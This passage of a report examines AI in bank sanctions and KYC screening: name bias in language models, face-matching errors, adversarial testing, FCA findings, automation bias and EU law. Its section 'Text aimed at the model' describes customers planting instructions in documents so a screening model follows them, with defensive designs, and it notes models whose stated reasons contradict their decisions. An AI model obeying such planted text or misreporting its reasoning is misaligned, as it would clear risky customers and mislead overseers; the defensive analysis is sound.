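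| Sender's name | All seven models | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 15.7% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| Spanish or French | 46.4% | 0% | 15% | 95% |
| Arabic, Hindi or Chinese, in original script | 92.4% | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| The same names in Latin letters | 52.9% | 0% | 23% | 100% |

Each model was tested on only ten names per language, so its individual figures are rough, but the overall pattern is clear. It was at least as strong for company names. Three of the models, DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen, come from Chinese companies. DeepSeek and Kimi classified every deposit under a Chinese name as possibly foreign, even when the name was written in Latin letters, and Qwen did so for 90% of those in Latin letters.

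The question encourages a cautious answer, and a name in Arabic script on an American bank statement may be slight evidence of a foreign sender. The results for names in Latin letters are therefore a fairer test. There, the models treated names like Mohammed as foreign more than three times as often as English names, although a US resident called Mohammed may well have an account at a local bank.

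Toles and colleagues narrowed the gap between English and other names by having each model rate its confidence in each deposit from 1 to 5 and dropping every answer below 5. The average gap fell from 58 points to 33. It fell from 42 points to zero for GPT-5.5 but stayed at 58 for Claude, because Claude stopped listing English, Spanish and French names while still listing nearly all those in other scripts. A bank therefore cannot assume that a correction that works on one model will work on another.

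The type of transfer service also mattered. On six questions unrelated to foreign payments, Gemini included a deposit 23 points more often when the deposit mentioned an informal transfer system such as hawala than when it mentioned a formal payment service from outside the US. For Claude the figure was 7 points lower. Many low-paid migrant workers use informal transfer systems to send money home.

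MortarBench tests mortgage work, but wrongly calling a deposit foreign could easily affect a KYC review too, even though it is not the same as refusing a customer. If a model counts the foreign payments in a customer's file and a risk score uses the count, a customer with Arabic-named relatives would look riskier even if they had never sent money abroad. Original scripts could cause missed matches as well as false suspicion, because Gopal and colleagues found that small models recognised far fewer true matches in Devanagari.

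No public test appears to have changed only the name or nationality in complete KYC files and measured whether a language model accepts, questions or refuses the customer. A bank could run one fairly cheaply with a few hundred fictitious files and several versions of each. It would need to record the model's questions as well as its decisions, since unequal treatment may lead to extra requests for documents long before it leads to refusals.

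### Errors in matching faces

Software that compares an applicant's face with a passport photo can also treat groups unequally. In 2019 the US standards agency NIST published tests of 189 algorithms on about 18 million photographs. False matches, in which the software takes two people for the same person, were often 10 to 100 times as common in some groups as in others. False match rates were highest for people from West and East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms developed in China had low rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that training photographs matter. Rates of wrongly rejecting genuine pairs varied less, usually by a factor of less than three.

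A false match can let an impostor open an account with someone else's passport. Suppose a vendor sets the threshold so that one in 100,000 impostors would pass in its reference group. In a group with a false match rate 50 times as high, one in 2,000 would pass. A stricter threshold would protect that group better but also reject more of its genuine applicants, the same trade-off as with names.

These figures are seven years old, and face recognition has improved greatly since, so they don't show how a particular current product performs. NIST also publishes results by group for individual algorithms. A bank should look up the exact version it uses, then test it with its own cameras, because poor lighting can affect some faces more than others.

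### Do the banks' defences hold up?

Banks reply that the law requires country checks and that they do not use ethnicity. The law does require some of these checks, as DNB's explanation and the rules on Russian deposits show. ING told the Institute that regulators would punish it severely for letting a single prohibited payment through. It also said it rarely has details about people who are not its customers, so it has to ask its customers for them.

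Van Praag largely sympathises with ING and blames the Dutch rules. The finance ministry's guidance allows almost no remaining risk. The EU's main regulation on Ukraine-related sanctions is more lenient, because it protects firms that did not know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect, that they were breaching it. For instant payments, EU law requires banks to screen their own customers every day, but not to check the recipient. Van Praag therefore proposes checking recipients only where there is a real risk, and accepts that a small prohibited payment will occasionally get through.

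That is a persuasive answer to the claim that banks must check every payment, although a Dutch bank still has to satisfy its own regulator. The claim also does not explain why ING repeatedly questioned the same customer and refused to give reasons. ING apologised in May 2025 and promised to ask fewer questions and communicate better, DutchNews.nl (2025) reported. The bank also admitted that it had overlooked customs such as using cash during religious holidays.

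A bank can leave ethnicity out of its data and still treat ethnic groups unequally, as the ING ruling and MortarBench show in different ways. The claim that banks do not use ethnicity may still be true, and some complaints of profiling do fail. In Kifid's *Uitspraak 2023 0049* (2023), customers said a bank employee had told them that their account was blocked because of a payment with an English description to someone with an unusual surname, but the complaints body did not find that ethnic profiling had been established. Error rates by group would be much better evidence in the banks' favour. In 2024, however, DNB found that the measures banks reported were more often general ones, such as codes of conduct and training.

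### Refusing an account over a US listing

A correct match can also lead to an unlawful refusal. In *LH v OTP banka*, which the EU's Court of Justice calls *Jenec*, a Slovenian bank refused in 2022 to open a basic payment account for a man on OFAC's list, saying that its system did not allow this. He had never been convicted of the offence behind the listing, and neither the UN, the EU nor Slovenia had sanctioned him, according to *European Court of Justice*, a summary by Albrecht vom Kolke, Benson and colleagues (2026) for the law firm Skadden.

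In its final judgment in *Banking services* on 11 June 2026, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a US listing is not enough on its own to justify refusing a basic account. The bank has to assess the individual customer's risk of money laundering and terrorist financing. It may count the listing as one factor, and it may still refuse if it cannot manage the risk with measures that suit its size. But it also has to consider that a basic account has limited uses, which lowers the risk.

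The ruling covers only basic accounts for consumers. Albrecht vom Kolke and colleagues also warn that a bank that accepts such a customer must still manage its own exposure to US sanctions, while a separate EU law limits how far European firms may comply with some of those sanctions.

Screening software therefore needs to treat a match with an EU list differently from a match with only a US list. A bank can test this with planted applicants who appear on one list, both or neither. If the system automatically refuses a basic account to a consumer who is only on the US list, it has matched the name correctly but skipped the assessment that the court requires.

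## Testing against people who try to deceive the system

Most tests of screening software measure how well it handles accidental variations, such as typing errors and inconsistent transliterations. But some customers try to deceive the software. They may alter an identity, forge a document or a face, use a front company, or put text in a document to influence the model that reads it. They can also learn from a refusal and try a different method.

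Average accuracy is a poor guide to how a screen will perform against people who try to deceive it. Suppose a bank tests its screen on 20 kinds of altered record, with five cases of each, and the screen stops 95 of the 100. If the five misses are spread across five kinds, the screen stopped at least four of the five cases of every kind. If they are all of one kind, it stopped none of that kind. Two screens with these results would do equally well against accidental alterations if all the kinds were equally common, but the second would be useless against someone who had found the kind it misses. A bank that expects deliberate deception should therefore plan around its screen's accuracy on the weakest group, such as the respelled Arabic-origin names in Huyut's test, rather than its average accuracy.

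### Repeated attempts

If a screen stops a share p of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is 1 − pⁿ. For a screen that stops 95% of attempts, that chance is 40% over 10 attempts and 64% over 20.

| Attempts | Screen stops 90% | Screen stops 95% | Screen stops 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 3 | 27% | 14% | 3% |
| 10 | 65% | 40% | 10% |
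| 20 | 88% | 64% | 18% |
| 38 | 98% | 86% | 32% |

The last row uses the number of attempts, not successes, in a real case. SC Media's *Cybercriminal caught after face-changing software glitch exposes identity* (2026) reports that Spanish police arrested a man who allegedly made 38 attempts to impersonate 30 people. His target was a company that issues digital certificates, which people use to prove their identity online and sign documents.

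Real attempts are rarely independent, and an opponent who learns from each refusal will do better than the table shows. If the bank links failed applications and blocks the applicant after the third, a dishonest applicant has only a 14% chance of getting past a screen that stops 95% of attempts. But linking is difficult when each application uses a different person's identity. Honest applicants with a poor camera or a worn passport can also fail three times, so they need a way to reach a member of staff.

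A bank can measure how well its system resists repeated attempts by giving testers a copy of the system, a set of fictitious customers and a fixed number of tries for each one. The testers should see only what a real applicant would see. The bank then reports the share of fictitious customers who got through within the limit and the share of all attempts that succeeded. After the bank repairs a weakness, new testers should repeat the exercise, because the repair may block only the cases that the first group tried.

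### One weakness at many firms

Banks that buy the same software may share its weaknesses. Suppose 20 banks each stop 95% of disguises. An opponent tries up to 20 disguises at the first bank and, if one works, uses it once at each of the others. The chance of finding one that works is 64%. If the banks' weaknesses are independent, that disguise will work at about one of the other 19 banks. The opponent then gets into 1.25 banks on average, counting the cases where no disguise works. If all 20 banks use the same model with the same settings, the disguise works everywhere and the opponent gets into 12.8 banks on average.

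Most firms probably fall between these extremes, because they choose their own thresholds and hold different customer data. A shared vendor can also fix a fault for all the firms it serves at once. A supervisor can find out how many firms share a weakness by running the same test at many of them, which a bank testing only its own system cannot do.

### What British supervisors found

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) built a tool that uses test data to check how well firms' screening identifies sanctioned people and organisations. The FCA's *Sanctions systems and controls* (2023) describes early findings from a programme that had assessed over 90 firms, including banks, insurers and payment companies. Some systems did not flag certain names on the official UK list, and some firms could not justify the omissions. Other systems missed sanctioned people because of minor variations in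 their names, although most of the firms reviewed used some form of fuzzy matching.

The FCA had assessed over 150 firms by 28 May 2026, when it published *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms*. When the test name matched the list exactly, 90% of the alerts identified the right party. When the name had small changes, such as minor spelling variations, 75% did. Both figures improved during the programme.

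As worded, these figures are shares of the alerts, not of the test names, so they do not measure recall. Suppose a tester enters 100 altered names, 60 of them raise one alert each, and 45 of those alerts point to the right party. Then 75% of the alerts are correct, but the system has found only 45% of the names.

The FCA also reports that some systems handled titles inconsistently or merged them into the name, and that titles and suffixes sometimes pushed the match score below the threshold. Some systems excluded one-word names or names containing digits by default. Long names exceeded character limits, and the system failed without an alert or needed manual help. In a separate case, a retail bank processed payments involving a person after they were added to the sanctions list, because its phonetic and spelling rules did not recognise legitimate variants of the name.

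In several cases the firm had to ask its vendor why a name had raised no alert. The FCA also found errors and omissions in the sanctions lists that vendors supplied. A vendor probably sends the same list to many customers, so one omission could affect them all, but the findings do not show how many firms shared a fault.

Some customer records contained placeholder dates instead of real dates of birth. A rule that clears alerts when dates of birth conflict could clear a listed person whose record has a placeholder. The software should treat known placeholders as missing dates.

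Few firms could have discovered such faults from real cases. The FCA found that, of the firms that reported using automated or repeat screening in 2024–25, 95% had identified no true match among their clients since 2022, and 98% had identified none among the payments they screened. Some of these firms may have had no sanctioned customers, while others may have had some and missed them.

The published tests cover exact names and small variations, but not people who adapt to evade the system. Firms could also learn to pass a test without improving much. *Synthetic Data and Anti-Money Laundering* (Gosland, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes an FCA project that created artificial data for testing money-laundering controls. The trade publication A-Team Insight reports a warning from the project that firms could tune their systems to patterns in the data without improving detection more broadly.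 The same could happen with name screening, so a supervisor should change the test names regularly and keep some of them secret.

### How much identity fraud uses AI

Few cases have been counted, and most are allegations. Besides the Spanish arrest in August 2026, Israel National News (2026) reported the arrest in June of a man who allegedly used AI agents to impersonate dozens of people and opened bank accounts in their names.

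The largest official count of complaints that mention AI is in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026). The bureau's internet crime centre received 22,364 of them in 2025, with losses of $893 million. According to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026), this was the first year for which the report detailed such losses. Investment scams accounted for $632 million, while identity theft accounted for only 460 complaints and $1.6 million.

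The 460 complaints come from victims, who may not know that a criminal used AI or opened an account in their name. Some may concern identity theft that did not involve a bank account. The true number of accounts opened with AI-made identities could be much higher than 460, but the complaints are too indirect to support an estimate.

Official warnings about this kind of deception are more common than counts of cases. In July 2026 FinCEN (2026), the US Treasury's financial-crime unit, told banks to watch for fraud rings that use stolen and fraudulent identities to obtain federal student aid. Orrick's *FinCEN alerts financial institutions of fraud schemes targeting federal student aid programs* (2026) adds that some of the fraudsters allegedly used AI to generate identities and complete coursework. In June, India's cybercrime centre warned banks about AI-made fakes in customer onboarding, according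 to The New Indian Express' *MHA warns against rising AI deepfake fraud targeting banks, fintechs* (2026).

Figures from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) cover fraud much more broadly. FATF (2026) reported in February that 156 jurisdictions, 90% of those it had assessed, had identified fraud as a major money-laundering risk. FATF's *Artificial Intelligence and Deepfakes* (December 2025) warns that criminals increasingly use deepfakes (realistic AI-made images, video or audio of people) to get past identity checks. It describes cases but does not count them. In one case, criminals used a fake video conference to persuade a finance chief to transfer $25 million, though this deceived an employee rather than a customer check.

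FinCEN (2024) reported that suspicious activity reports about deepfakes had risen since 2023. Criminals had opened accounts with identities that banks suspected were made with AI, then used the accounts to launder money from other frauds. Banks often detected the fakes when they reviewed account-opening documents a second time, which suggests that the first check had missed many of them. The rise could reflect more fraud, better detection or greater awareness among the staff who file the reports.

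### Checking outside the applicant's control

Comparing an applicant's face with a passport photo shows only that the two images match. If the applicant supplies both, both could be forged. FinCEN and FATF therefore recommend live checks, in which the applicant has to respond on camera or the software looks for signs of a real person. They also recommend confirming identity in more than one way. Neither body gives error rates for these measures. In 2024, according to FinCEN, the US Department of Homeland Security was running independent tests of how well commercial products detect fake documents, match selfies and recognise a live person.

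A bank can check a document with its issuer, which works however realistic a forgery looks. The issuer can confirm the details directly, or the document can carry a digital signature, as passport chips and some government digital credentials do. The bank's software uses the issuer's public key to verify that nobody has changed the signed data. This is probably the best defence against an altered document, but it does not prove that the person presenting the document is its rightful holder. A fraudster may also have deceived the issuer, as the Spanish suspect allegedly tried to do. Older documents may have no chip, and some issuers may not answer queries, so honest customers need another, usually slower, route.

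Independent data can expose a front company or a false account of a trade. In a case described by the FCA, an insurer accepted a customer's contractual assurances about a cargo. When the customer made a claim, the insurer found inconsistencies and analysed the ship's movements for itself. It could not resolve its concerns about Russian oil, so it reported the matter. In a case from FATF, a financial institution asked a suspicious company for photographs of its premises. The institution's software found that the background closely resembled a forgery from an earlier high-risk customer.

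These are single successes, so we can't calculate a detection rate from them. The data and the extra investigation cost money, and even honest firms may have few independent records if they are new or very small. The sources also have to be independent of each other, since two databases that copied their details from the company's own website amount to one source.

### Text aimed at the model

A language model receives the bank's instructions and the customer's document as one sequence of text, so it may follow instructions that the customer wrote in the document. An agent that searches the press may likewise follow instructions on a web page. The bank can label such material as untrusted and tell the model to ignore any instructions in it, but the model may still follow them.

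In a safer design, the model that reads the document returns only fixed fields, such as names, dates and shareholdings, and ordinary code checks their format. A separate step decides on the alert without access to the document. Misleading text could still cause the model to enter a wrong value, but the model cannot clear anyone. However, the second step loses context, such as a footnote explaining that a shareholder holds the shares for somebody else.

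The format check can also cause missed matches. If it rejects long names or names containing digits, it will repeat the failures the FCA found. A person should therefore review any file with a rejected field.

To measure how well the separation works, a bank can process pairs of documents that are identical except that one contains a harmless, irrelevant instruction. It then counts how often the fields or the decision differ within a pair. The bank should also process some documents twice without changing them, as in the paired tests of names.

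### A second method and a hidden threshold

Two checks that each miss 5% of attempts would together miss only 0.25% if their failures were independent, but failures often overlap. In Huyut's test, the added embedding search found only about a quarter of the listed customers that the fuzzy search had missed, and it produced more alerts. The test used ordinary spelling variants rather than deliberate deception.

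The second method should rely on different evidence where possible. Two language models may have learned from much the same text, so they could misread the same name. Checking identity numbers or addresses is less likely to fail for the same reason, though an applicant with a false identity may have falsified those too.

Withholding the exact matching threshold takes little effort but is probably the weakest of these defences. An opponent can learn something from every acceptance or refusal, and if a bank uses its vendor's published default, the threshold is already public. The benefit is also hard to measure, because a bank rarely learns why someone gave up.

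Secrecy can also harm honest customers, as ING's unexplained blocks did. A bank can usually tell a customer that a date of birth caused the delay without revealing the score or the threshold. Its auditors and supervisors still need the exact settings.

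## Designing human review that catches the machine's errors

A person who reviews a model's decisions adds safety only by noticing the wrong ones. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own check would contradict it, makes that less likely. So does complacency, or checking less carefully because the machine is usually right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how people then overlook problems that an automated system fails to flag and act on its incorrect advice. In sanctions screening, both errors can lead a reviewer to let a wrongly cleared alert stand.

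### Why agreeing is nearly always right

In the example of the bank with a million customers, the model clears about 19,600 false alerts and, on average, 0.19 true ones. A reviewer who approved every clearance without reading it would be wrong about once in 103,000 decisions. A careful reviewer who spent ten minutes on each would see a wrong clearance about once in ten working years. A reviewer who approved it would probably never find out, because a missed match leaves no record.

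Rarity also changes how people judge what they see. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or healthy. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51% of them on average, and the miss rate fell as cancerous cells became more common. Among the bank's alerts, true matches are about 200 times rarer than the cancerous cells were. Comparing dates and names is a different task from judging an image, so the 51% figure doesn't apply to alerts, but reviewers probably also miss a larger share of true matches when those matches are rarer.

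### Trials with compliance staff

There is little research on how well compliance staff catch a model's mistakes. *Dynamic Trust Modulation and Human Oversight in AI-Driven AML Systems* (Diaz, Alsadoon and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the literature on money-laundering controls and found few studies of how staff work with AI or regain trust in it after an error.

The most direct trial is Bagashvili's (2025) master's thesis, *AI for Anti-Money Laundering*, which tested 52 of the roughly 60 people in a Georgian bank's anti-money-laundering division. Each did four tasks: reviewing a contract in Slovak, summarising a company from a Russian document, searching the press for bad news about a company, and checking the background of an account applicant. Half the participants used a language model for the first and third tasks, and the other half used it for the second and fourth.

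With the model, average time per task fell from 28.5 minutes to 13.8, accuracy rose from 78.3% to 83.9%, and the corrections staff had to make fell from 1.23 per task to 0.71. The time saving is large enough to be convincing. The gain in accuracy is less certain, because the analysis treats 104 pairs of results as independent although they come from 52 people. The abstract also contradicts the rest of the thesis by describing five tasks and separate groups with and without AI.

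Bagashvili planted no errors in the model's output, so the trial could not measure automation bias. About 16% of the work done with the model's help was still wrong or incomplete, and the thesis does not separate model errors that staff accepted from errors staff made themselves. Some staff may have accepted the model's answers too quickly, since people who spent longer on a task with the model tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.44), and this link was much weaker without the model (0.16). Differences between the tasks could also explain this pattern.

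Other studies asked professionals for their opinions. In *Co-Investigator AI* (2025), six investigators rated AI drafts of suspicious activity reports as 70% complete and put the time saved at 61%. In *Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity* (2026), 24 money-laundering specialists preferred explanations that traced a path of transactions over those that listed separate features. Neither result shows that reviewers caught more errors.

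A more readable explanation could make reviewers catch fewer errors. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) evaluated an AI agent that could depart from a fraud classifier's verdict if it gave reasons. The agent's coherent reasons inspired confidence but did not reflect better judgment. A bank should therefore measure separately whether its reviewers rely on the model's decision and whether they rely on its explanation, especially since some models' decisions contradict their stated reasons.

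Police work offers a more encouraging example. In *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage* (2026), analysts often checked the AI's suggestions against their usual method of comparing offenders' behaviour. But they knew that researchers were studying them and may have been more careful than normal.

### Stronger evidence from other fields

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, a medium-sized gain. But in the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, with only small human audits, and results varied widely between studies. Still, the pattern matches the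 same researchers' earlier analysis of mostly older systems. Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, which gives some support to letting code compare the dates and a model judge the names.

Those averages don't show what happens when the machine is wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports that when an AI's advice was incorrect, clinicians were right 50% of the time with the advice and 62% without it. When the system withheld advice it was unsure about, they were right 55% of the time. Withholding advice helped overall, but it led clinicians to miss more true cases. A bank that hides uncertain recommendations should therefore check how its reviewers handle alerts that arrive without one.

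More information doesn't necessarily help people recognise bad advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people followed correct advice or rejected incorrect advice in 61.8% of trials, which rose to 66.9% when the AI added explanations and more detailed advice. The rate rose because people followed the AI more often, not because they got better at telling its good advice from its bad. Across all conditions, people rejected correct advice in 20.8% of trials and incorrect advice in 9.7%.

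Attention also fades quickly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants received work from an AI agent that sometimes contained a hidden defect. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects immediately after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small. Participants who missed a defect often remained highly confident, so asking reviewers how sure they are is a poor substitute for testing them.

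*Bias in the Loop* (Kern and Kreuter, 2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, participants corrected fewer wrong suggestions when corrections took extra work or when they had more favourable attitudes to AI. Many review screens probably let a reviewer approve a clearance with one click but require a written justification to overturn it. A bank could require the same short note for either decision.

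Reviewers can also follow advice selectively. In an experiment on predictions of teachers' performance, participants more readily accepted a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert made no significant difference. The pattern did not appear in a later repeat with civil servants. The first result is still a good reason to compare how often reviewers accept "escalate" recommendations for customers with Arabic names and those with Dutch names, because a reviewer could add to a model's unequal treatment instead of correcting it.

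Banks cannot use these percentages as estimates for their own staff. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most experiments on oversight use artificial checking tasks. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine studies found automation bias and four did not, but studies of specialists doing their own kind of work found much weaker bias or none. Trained staff who answer for their decisions may therefore do better than the participants in most experiments. But experimenters usually make the AI err often enough to measure the effect within an hour or so, and no experiment has reproduced a job in which one in 100,000 of the machine's clearances is wrong.

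### Why random checks find almost nothing

Many firms would check a model by rereading a random sample of the alerts it cleared. In the example, a sample of 500 has only about a 0.5% chance of containing a wrongly cleared customer. A clean sample is also weak evidence that the model is good. The much worse model in the example discards half of the true alerts, or 4.75 listed customers on average, yet a sample of 500 would contain none of them about 88% of the time. Rereading all 19,600 clearances would expose that model, but it would take about 3,300 hours and cancel the time the model was supposed to save.

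Random samples are useful for finding common faults. If the software misread the date of birth in 3% of the cleared files, a reviewer who checked a random sample of 500 against the passports would find about 15 errors. A small random sample is worth keeping for this purpose, but the bank should not report it as a test for missed matches.

Where the errors are more common, auditing can save people more review work than it adds. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) simulated a rule that allows automatic decisions on payments only after audits provide enough evidence that those decisions are safe. On one dataset, auditing 10% of automated decisions left people with 23.2% of all cases to review, including the audits. Auditing only 5% raised their share to 27.0%, because there was less evidence to justify automation, and auditing 30% raised it to 37.6%. On two other datasets,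 low audit rates left people to review nearly every case. Random audits of sanctions alerts would provide far less evidence, because listed customers are much rarer than fraudulent payments.

### What planted cases can establish

A bank can get around this rarity by making up listed customers. Suppose it plants n of them and the system misses none. If the true miss rate on such cases were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. To say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below p, the bank needs enough cases to make that chance 5% or less:

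n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p)

For a miss rate of 2%, this gives 149 cases. The table also shows how many cases the bank needs if it decides in advance to tolerate one miss.

| To show a miss rate below | Cases with no miss | Cases with at most one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 947 |

The bank has to choose the number of cases before it starts. If it adds cases after each miss until the figures look acceptable, the 95% confidence level no longer holds. The no-miss test is also strict. A model that misses 1.5% of listed people, the lowest rate in Huyut's main test, would pass it on 149 cases only about one time in ten.

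The result applies only to cases like the planted ones, so a bank that wants the same assurance for five kinds of name needs 149 cases of each kind. The cases should also be reasonably independent, because 149 variants of one listed person's name mostly repeat the same test.

Testing reviewers takes longer than testing a model because the bank must mix planted alerts into the reviewers' ordinary work. If ten reviewers share 149 planted alerts and miss none, the upper limit on the team's average miss rate is 2%, but each person has seen only about 15. A reviewer who catches all 15 could still have a true miss rate as high as 18%. At ten minutes per alert, a reviewer handles about 40 a day. Planting one alert a day would test each reviewer on about 220 a year, and a reviewer who missed none would have an upper limit of about 1.4%.

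Some of these alerts should arrive with a wrong recommendation to clear. Otherwise the bank learns whether reviewers can recognise a listed person, but not whether they still do so when the machine recommends clearing the alert. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work, describes a way to measure this effect. The reviewer records a decision, sees the machine's advice and then decides again. Changing a correct decision to match incorrect advice counts as automation bias, whereas a decision that was wrong from the start is an ordinary mistake.

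### Which alerts people should read, and how

The next table uses invented figures to compare several review arrangements for the bank in the example. In this example, people catch half of the model's wrong clearances when they can see its recommendation and 90% when they decide before seeing it. The bank can also pick out 1,000 high-risk clearances that contain half of the wrong ones. A real bank would have to measure its own rates with planted cases.

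| What people read | Alerts | Hours | Wrong clearances caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated alerts only | 410 | 68 | 0% |
| Also 500 random clearances, deciding first | 910 | 152 | 2% |
| Also 1,000 high-risk clearances, recommendation visible | 1,410 | 235 | 25% |
| Also 1,000 high-risk clearances, deciding first | 1,410 | 235 | 45% |
| Every alert, recommendation visible | 20,010 | 3,335 | 50% |
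| Every alert, deciding first | 20,010 | 3,335 | 90% |

Reviewing only the escalated alerts is cheapest and protects innocent customers from the model's false alarms, but it cannot correct wrong clearances, because nobody reviews them. Huyut therefore argues that banks should draw their review samples from the cleared alerts. Reviewers of escalated alerts also get used to clearing them, because only one in 44 is a true match. If they wrongly clear 5% of the true matches, they miss 0.47 listed customers, more than twice as many as the model missed.

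Reviewing unflagged cases as well as flagged ones can catch errors that the AI misses. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated the review of US food-aid payments. When the AI found fewer errors than the main scenario assumed, 17 jurisdictions reached the target by reviewing only flagged cases, and 25 reached it when unflagged cases also received ordinary review. Payment errors are common enough for ordinary review to find them, but in sanctions screening the bank has to choose which clearances to read.

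Good candidates for human review include clearances based on the name alone, files without a full date of birth, names from languages the system has handled badly, and alerts on which two models disagree. This selection is limited to weaknesses the bank already knows about. The bank also can't easily measure what share of wrong clearances it catches without planting test cases across the whole range of alerts.

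Asking reviewers to decide before they see the model's recommendation gives the bank an independent judgment and a record of it. This takes discipline and probably some extra time. It works only if reviewers can't infer the recommendation from the queue. If the 1,000 cleared alerts arrive in a separate folder, every reviewer knows that the model cleared them, so the bank should mix them with the escalated ones.

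Having reviewers decide before they see the machine's advice does not remove automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US military academy with members of the public. Participants identified something themselves and then saw advice, and they changed a correct answer to an incorrect one at a rate of 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other. The experiment did not test whether people act when a system gives no warning, which is closer to the problem with cleared alerts. A simple safeguard is to let a reviewer's first decision to escalate stand unless a second person agrees to clear the alert. This will send some more innocent customers to an investigator, but that error is much less serious than a missed match.

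In the table's example, having a second reviewer who also decides first check the 1,000 high-risk clearances would take another 167 hours. If the two reviewers' errors were independent, the share of wrong clearances caught would rise from 45% to 49.5%. The bank would catch more by spending those hours on another 1,000 clearances if they contained more than 5% of all wrong clearances.

The rule for combining reviewers' decisions also affects how many true matches a bank catches. If each of three reviewers has a chance p of recognising a true match, and their errors are independent, the chance that a majority recognises it is p³ + 3p²(1 − p). This is lower than p whenever p is below one half. Epping and colleagues found this effect with the rarest cancerous cells, where a majority of seven students missed more than a typical student did. A bank should therefore escalate an alert if either of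 two reviewers wants to. Two reviewers who each recognise 49% of true matches would together find 74% if their errors were independent, though they would also escalate more innocent customers. The second reviewer must not see the first one's decision, so that they judge the alert themselves instead of just approving that decision.

Planted cases can train reviewers as well as test them. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment with 290 people who labelled cell images, of which 20% were cancerous. A third of the images had known answers, and people got immediate feedback on these. When half of the feedback images were cancerous instead of 20%, people missed fewer cancerous cells among the other images but raised more false alarms. A bank can use the same effect to counter reviewers' habit of clearing alerts, and can adjust its strength by changing how many listed people it plants. Attention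 fell quickly in *Looks Fine to Me*, which suggests spreading the planted cases through the year instead of holding one annual test.

Staff should know that the bank plants test cases, but not which ones they are. The system has to intercept each planted alert after the reviewer's decision so that nobody freezes a fictitious account or reports it to the authorities. If managers punish every miss, reviewers may protect themselves by escalating everything. The cases should also be realistic, because reviewers who can recognise them will be careful only with those alerts.

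### What EU law requires

Article 76(5) of the EU's anti-money-laundering regulation requires "meaningful human intervention" from 10 July 2027. Huyut notes that the requirement covers decisions to increase or reduce the checks on a customer, as well as decisions to accept, refuse or keep one. Article 76(5) sets no minimum number of reviewers or minutes per case.

It is also unclear whether clearing a sanctions alert counts as such a decision. Clearing an alert on a new applicant in effect opens the account, if nothing else is blocking it. Clearing one on a single payment by an existing customer fits the wording less well. Huyut points out that, if clearances do count, a model that saves work by sending fewer alerts to people also reduces the human intervention the law requires. Reviewing only escalated alerts would then leave most decisions without human intervention.

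Having someone approve the clearances in bulk would be a weak answer, because a person who signed off all 19,600 in a 35-hour week would have about six seconds for each. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls this kind of arrangement "fictional human oversight". It proposes testing whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection within the organisation to reach their own judgment, and whether they actually change outcomes. A bank that could show such results, along with the share of planted cases its reviewers caught, would have a much better argument than one that could only show signatures, although this is not a legal standard.

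The EU AI Act explicitly mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, explain that Article 14 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, and to enable those people to "remain aware" of this bias. Article 26 requires the organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to competent people. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, the Act generally requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it.

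Laux and Ruschemeier criticise the awareness rule because it binds the provider, while the organisation using the system controls many causes of automation bias, such as workload and training. A provider might also think that an on-screen warning is enough. They argue for reading the rule as a duty to take measures that work. They also say the rule is hard to enforce, because proving that a reviewer relied too much on a machine usually requires knowing the right answer. In sanctions screening, planted cases solve that problem because the bank already knows the answers, at least for the kinds of names and records it includes.

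The Act's oversight rules probably do not cover most sanctions screening. They apply to high-risk systems, which are either connected with products under EU safety law or used for purposes listed in the Act's third annex. The annex does not name sanctions or KYC screening. Bagashvili writes that the Act classes anti-money-laundering systems as high-risk but cites no provision. A system that also assesses people's creditworthiness could still be high-risk because of that use, so a bank needs to check everything its software does. For sanctions screening alone, Article 76(5) is likely to matter more.

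## Monitoring a live system and answering for its failures

A screening system that passes its tests at launch can fail later, because lists, customers and software change. It can also lack some of its data from the start, and tests that cover only the records it received will not detect this. The FCA has fined two British banks, Starling and Metro, whose systems ran for years without data they needed.

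### Starling screened against 39 of 3,088 names

The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) on Starling, an app-based bank, describes a wrong setting in the bank's screening system. From July 2017, the system checked individual customers only against listed people with UK citizenship or residency. When Starling found the mistake in January 2023, the system was using 39 of the 3,088 names on the UK list. At least one sanctioned person had opened an account.

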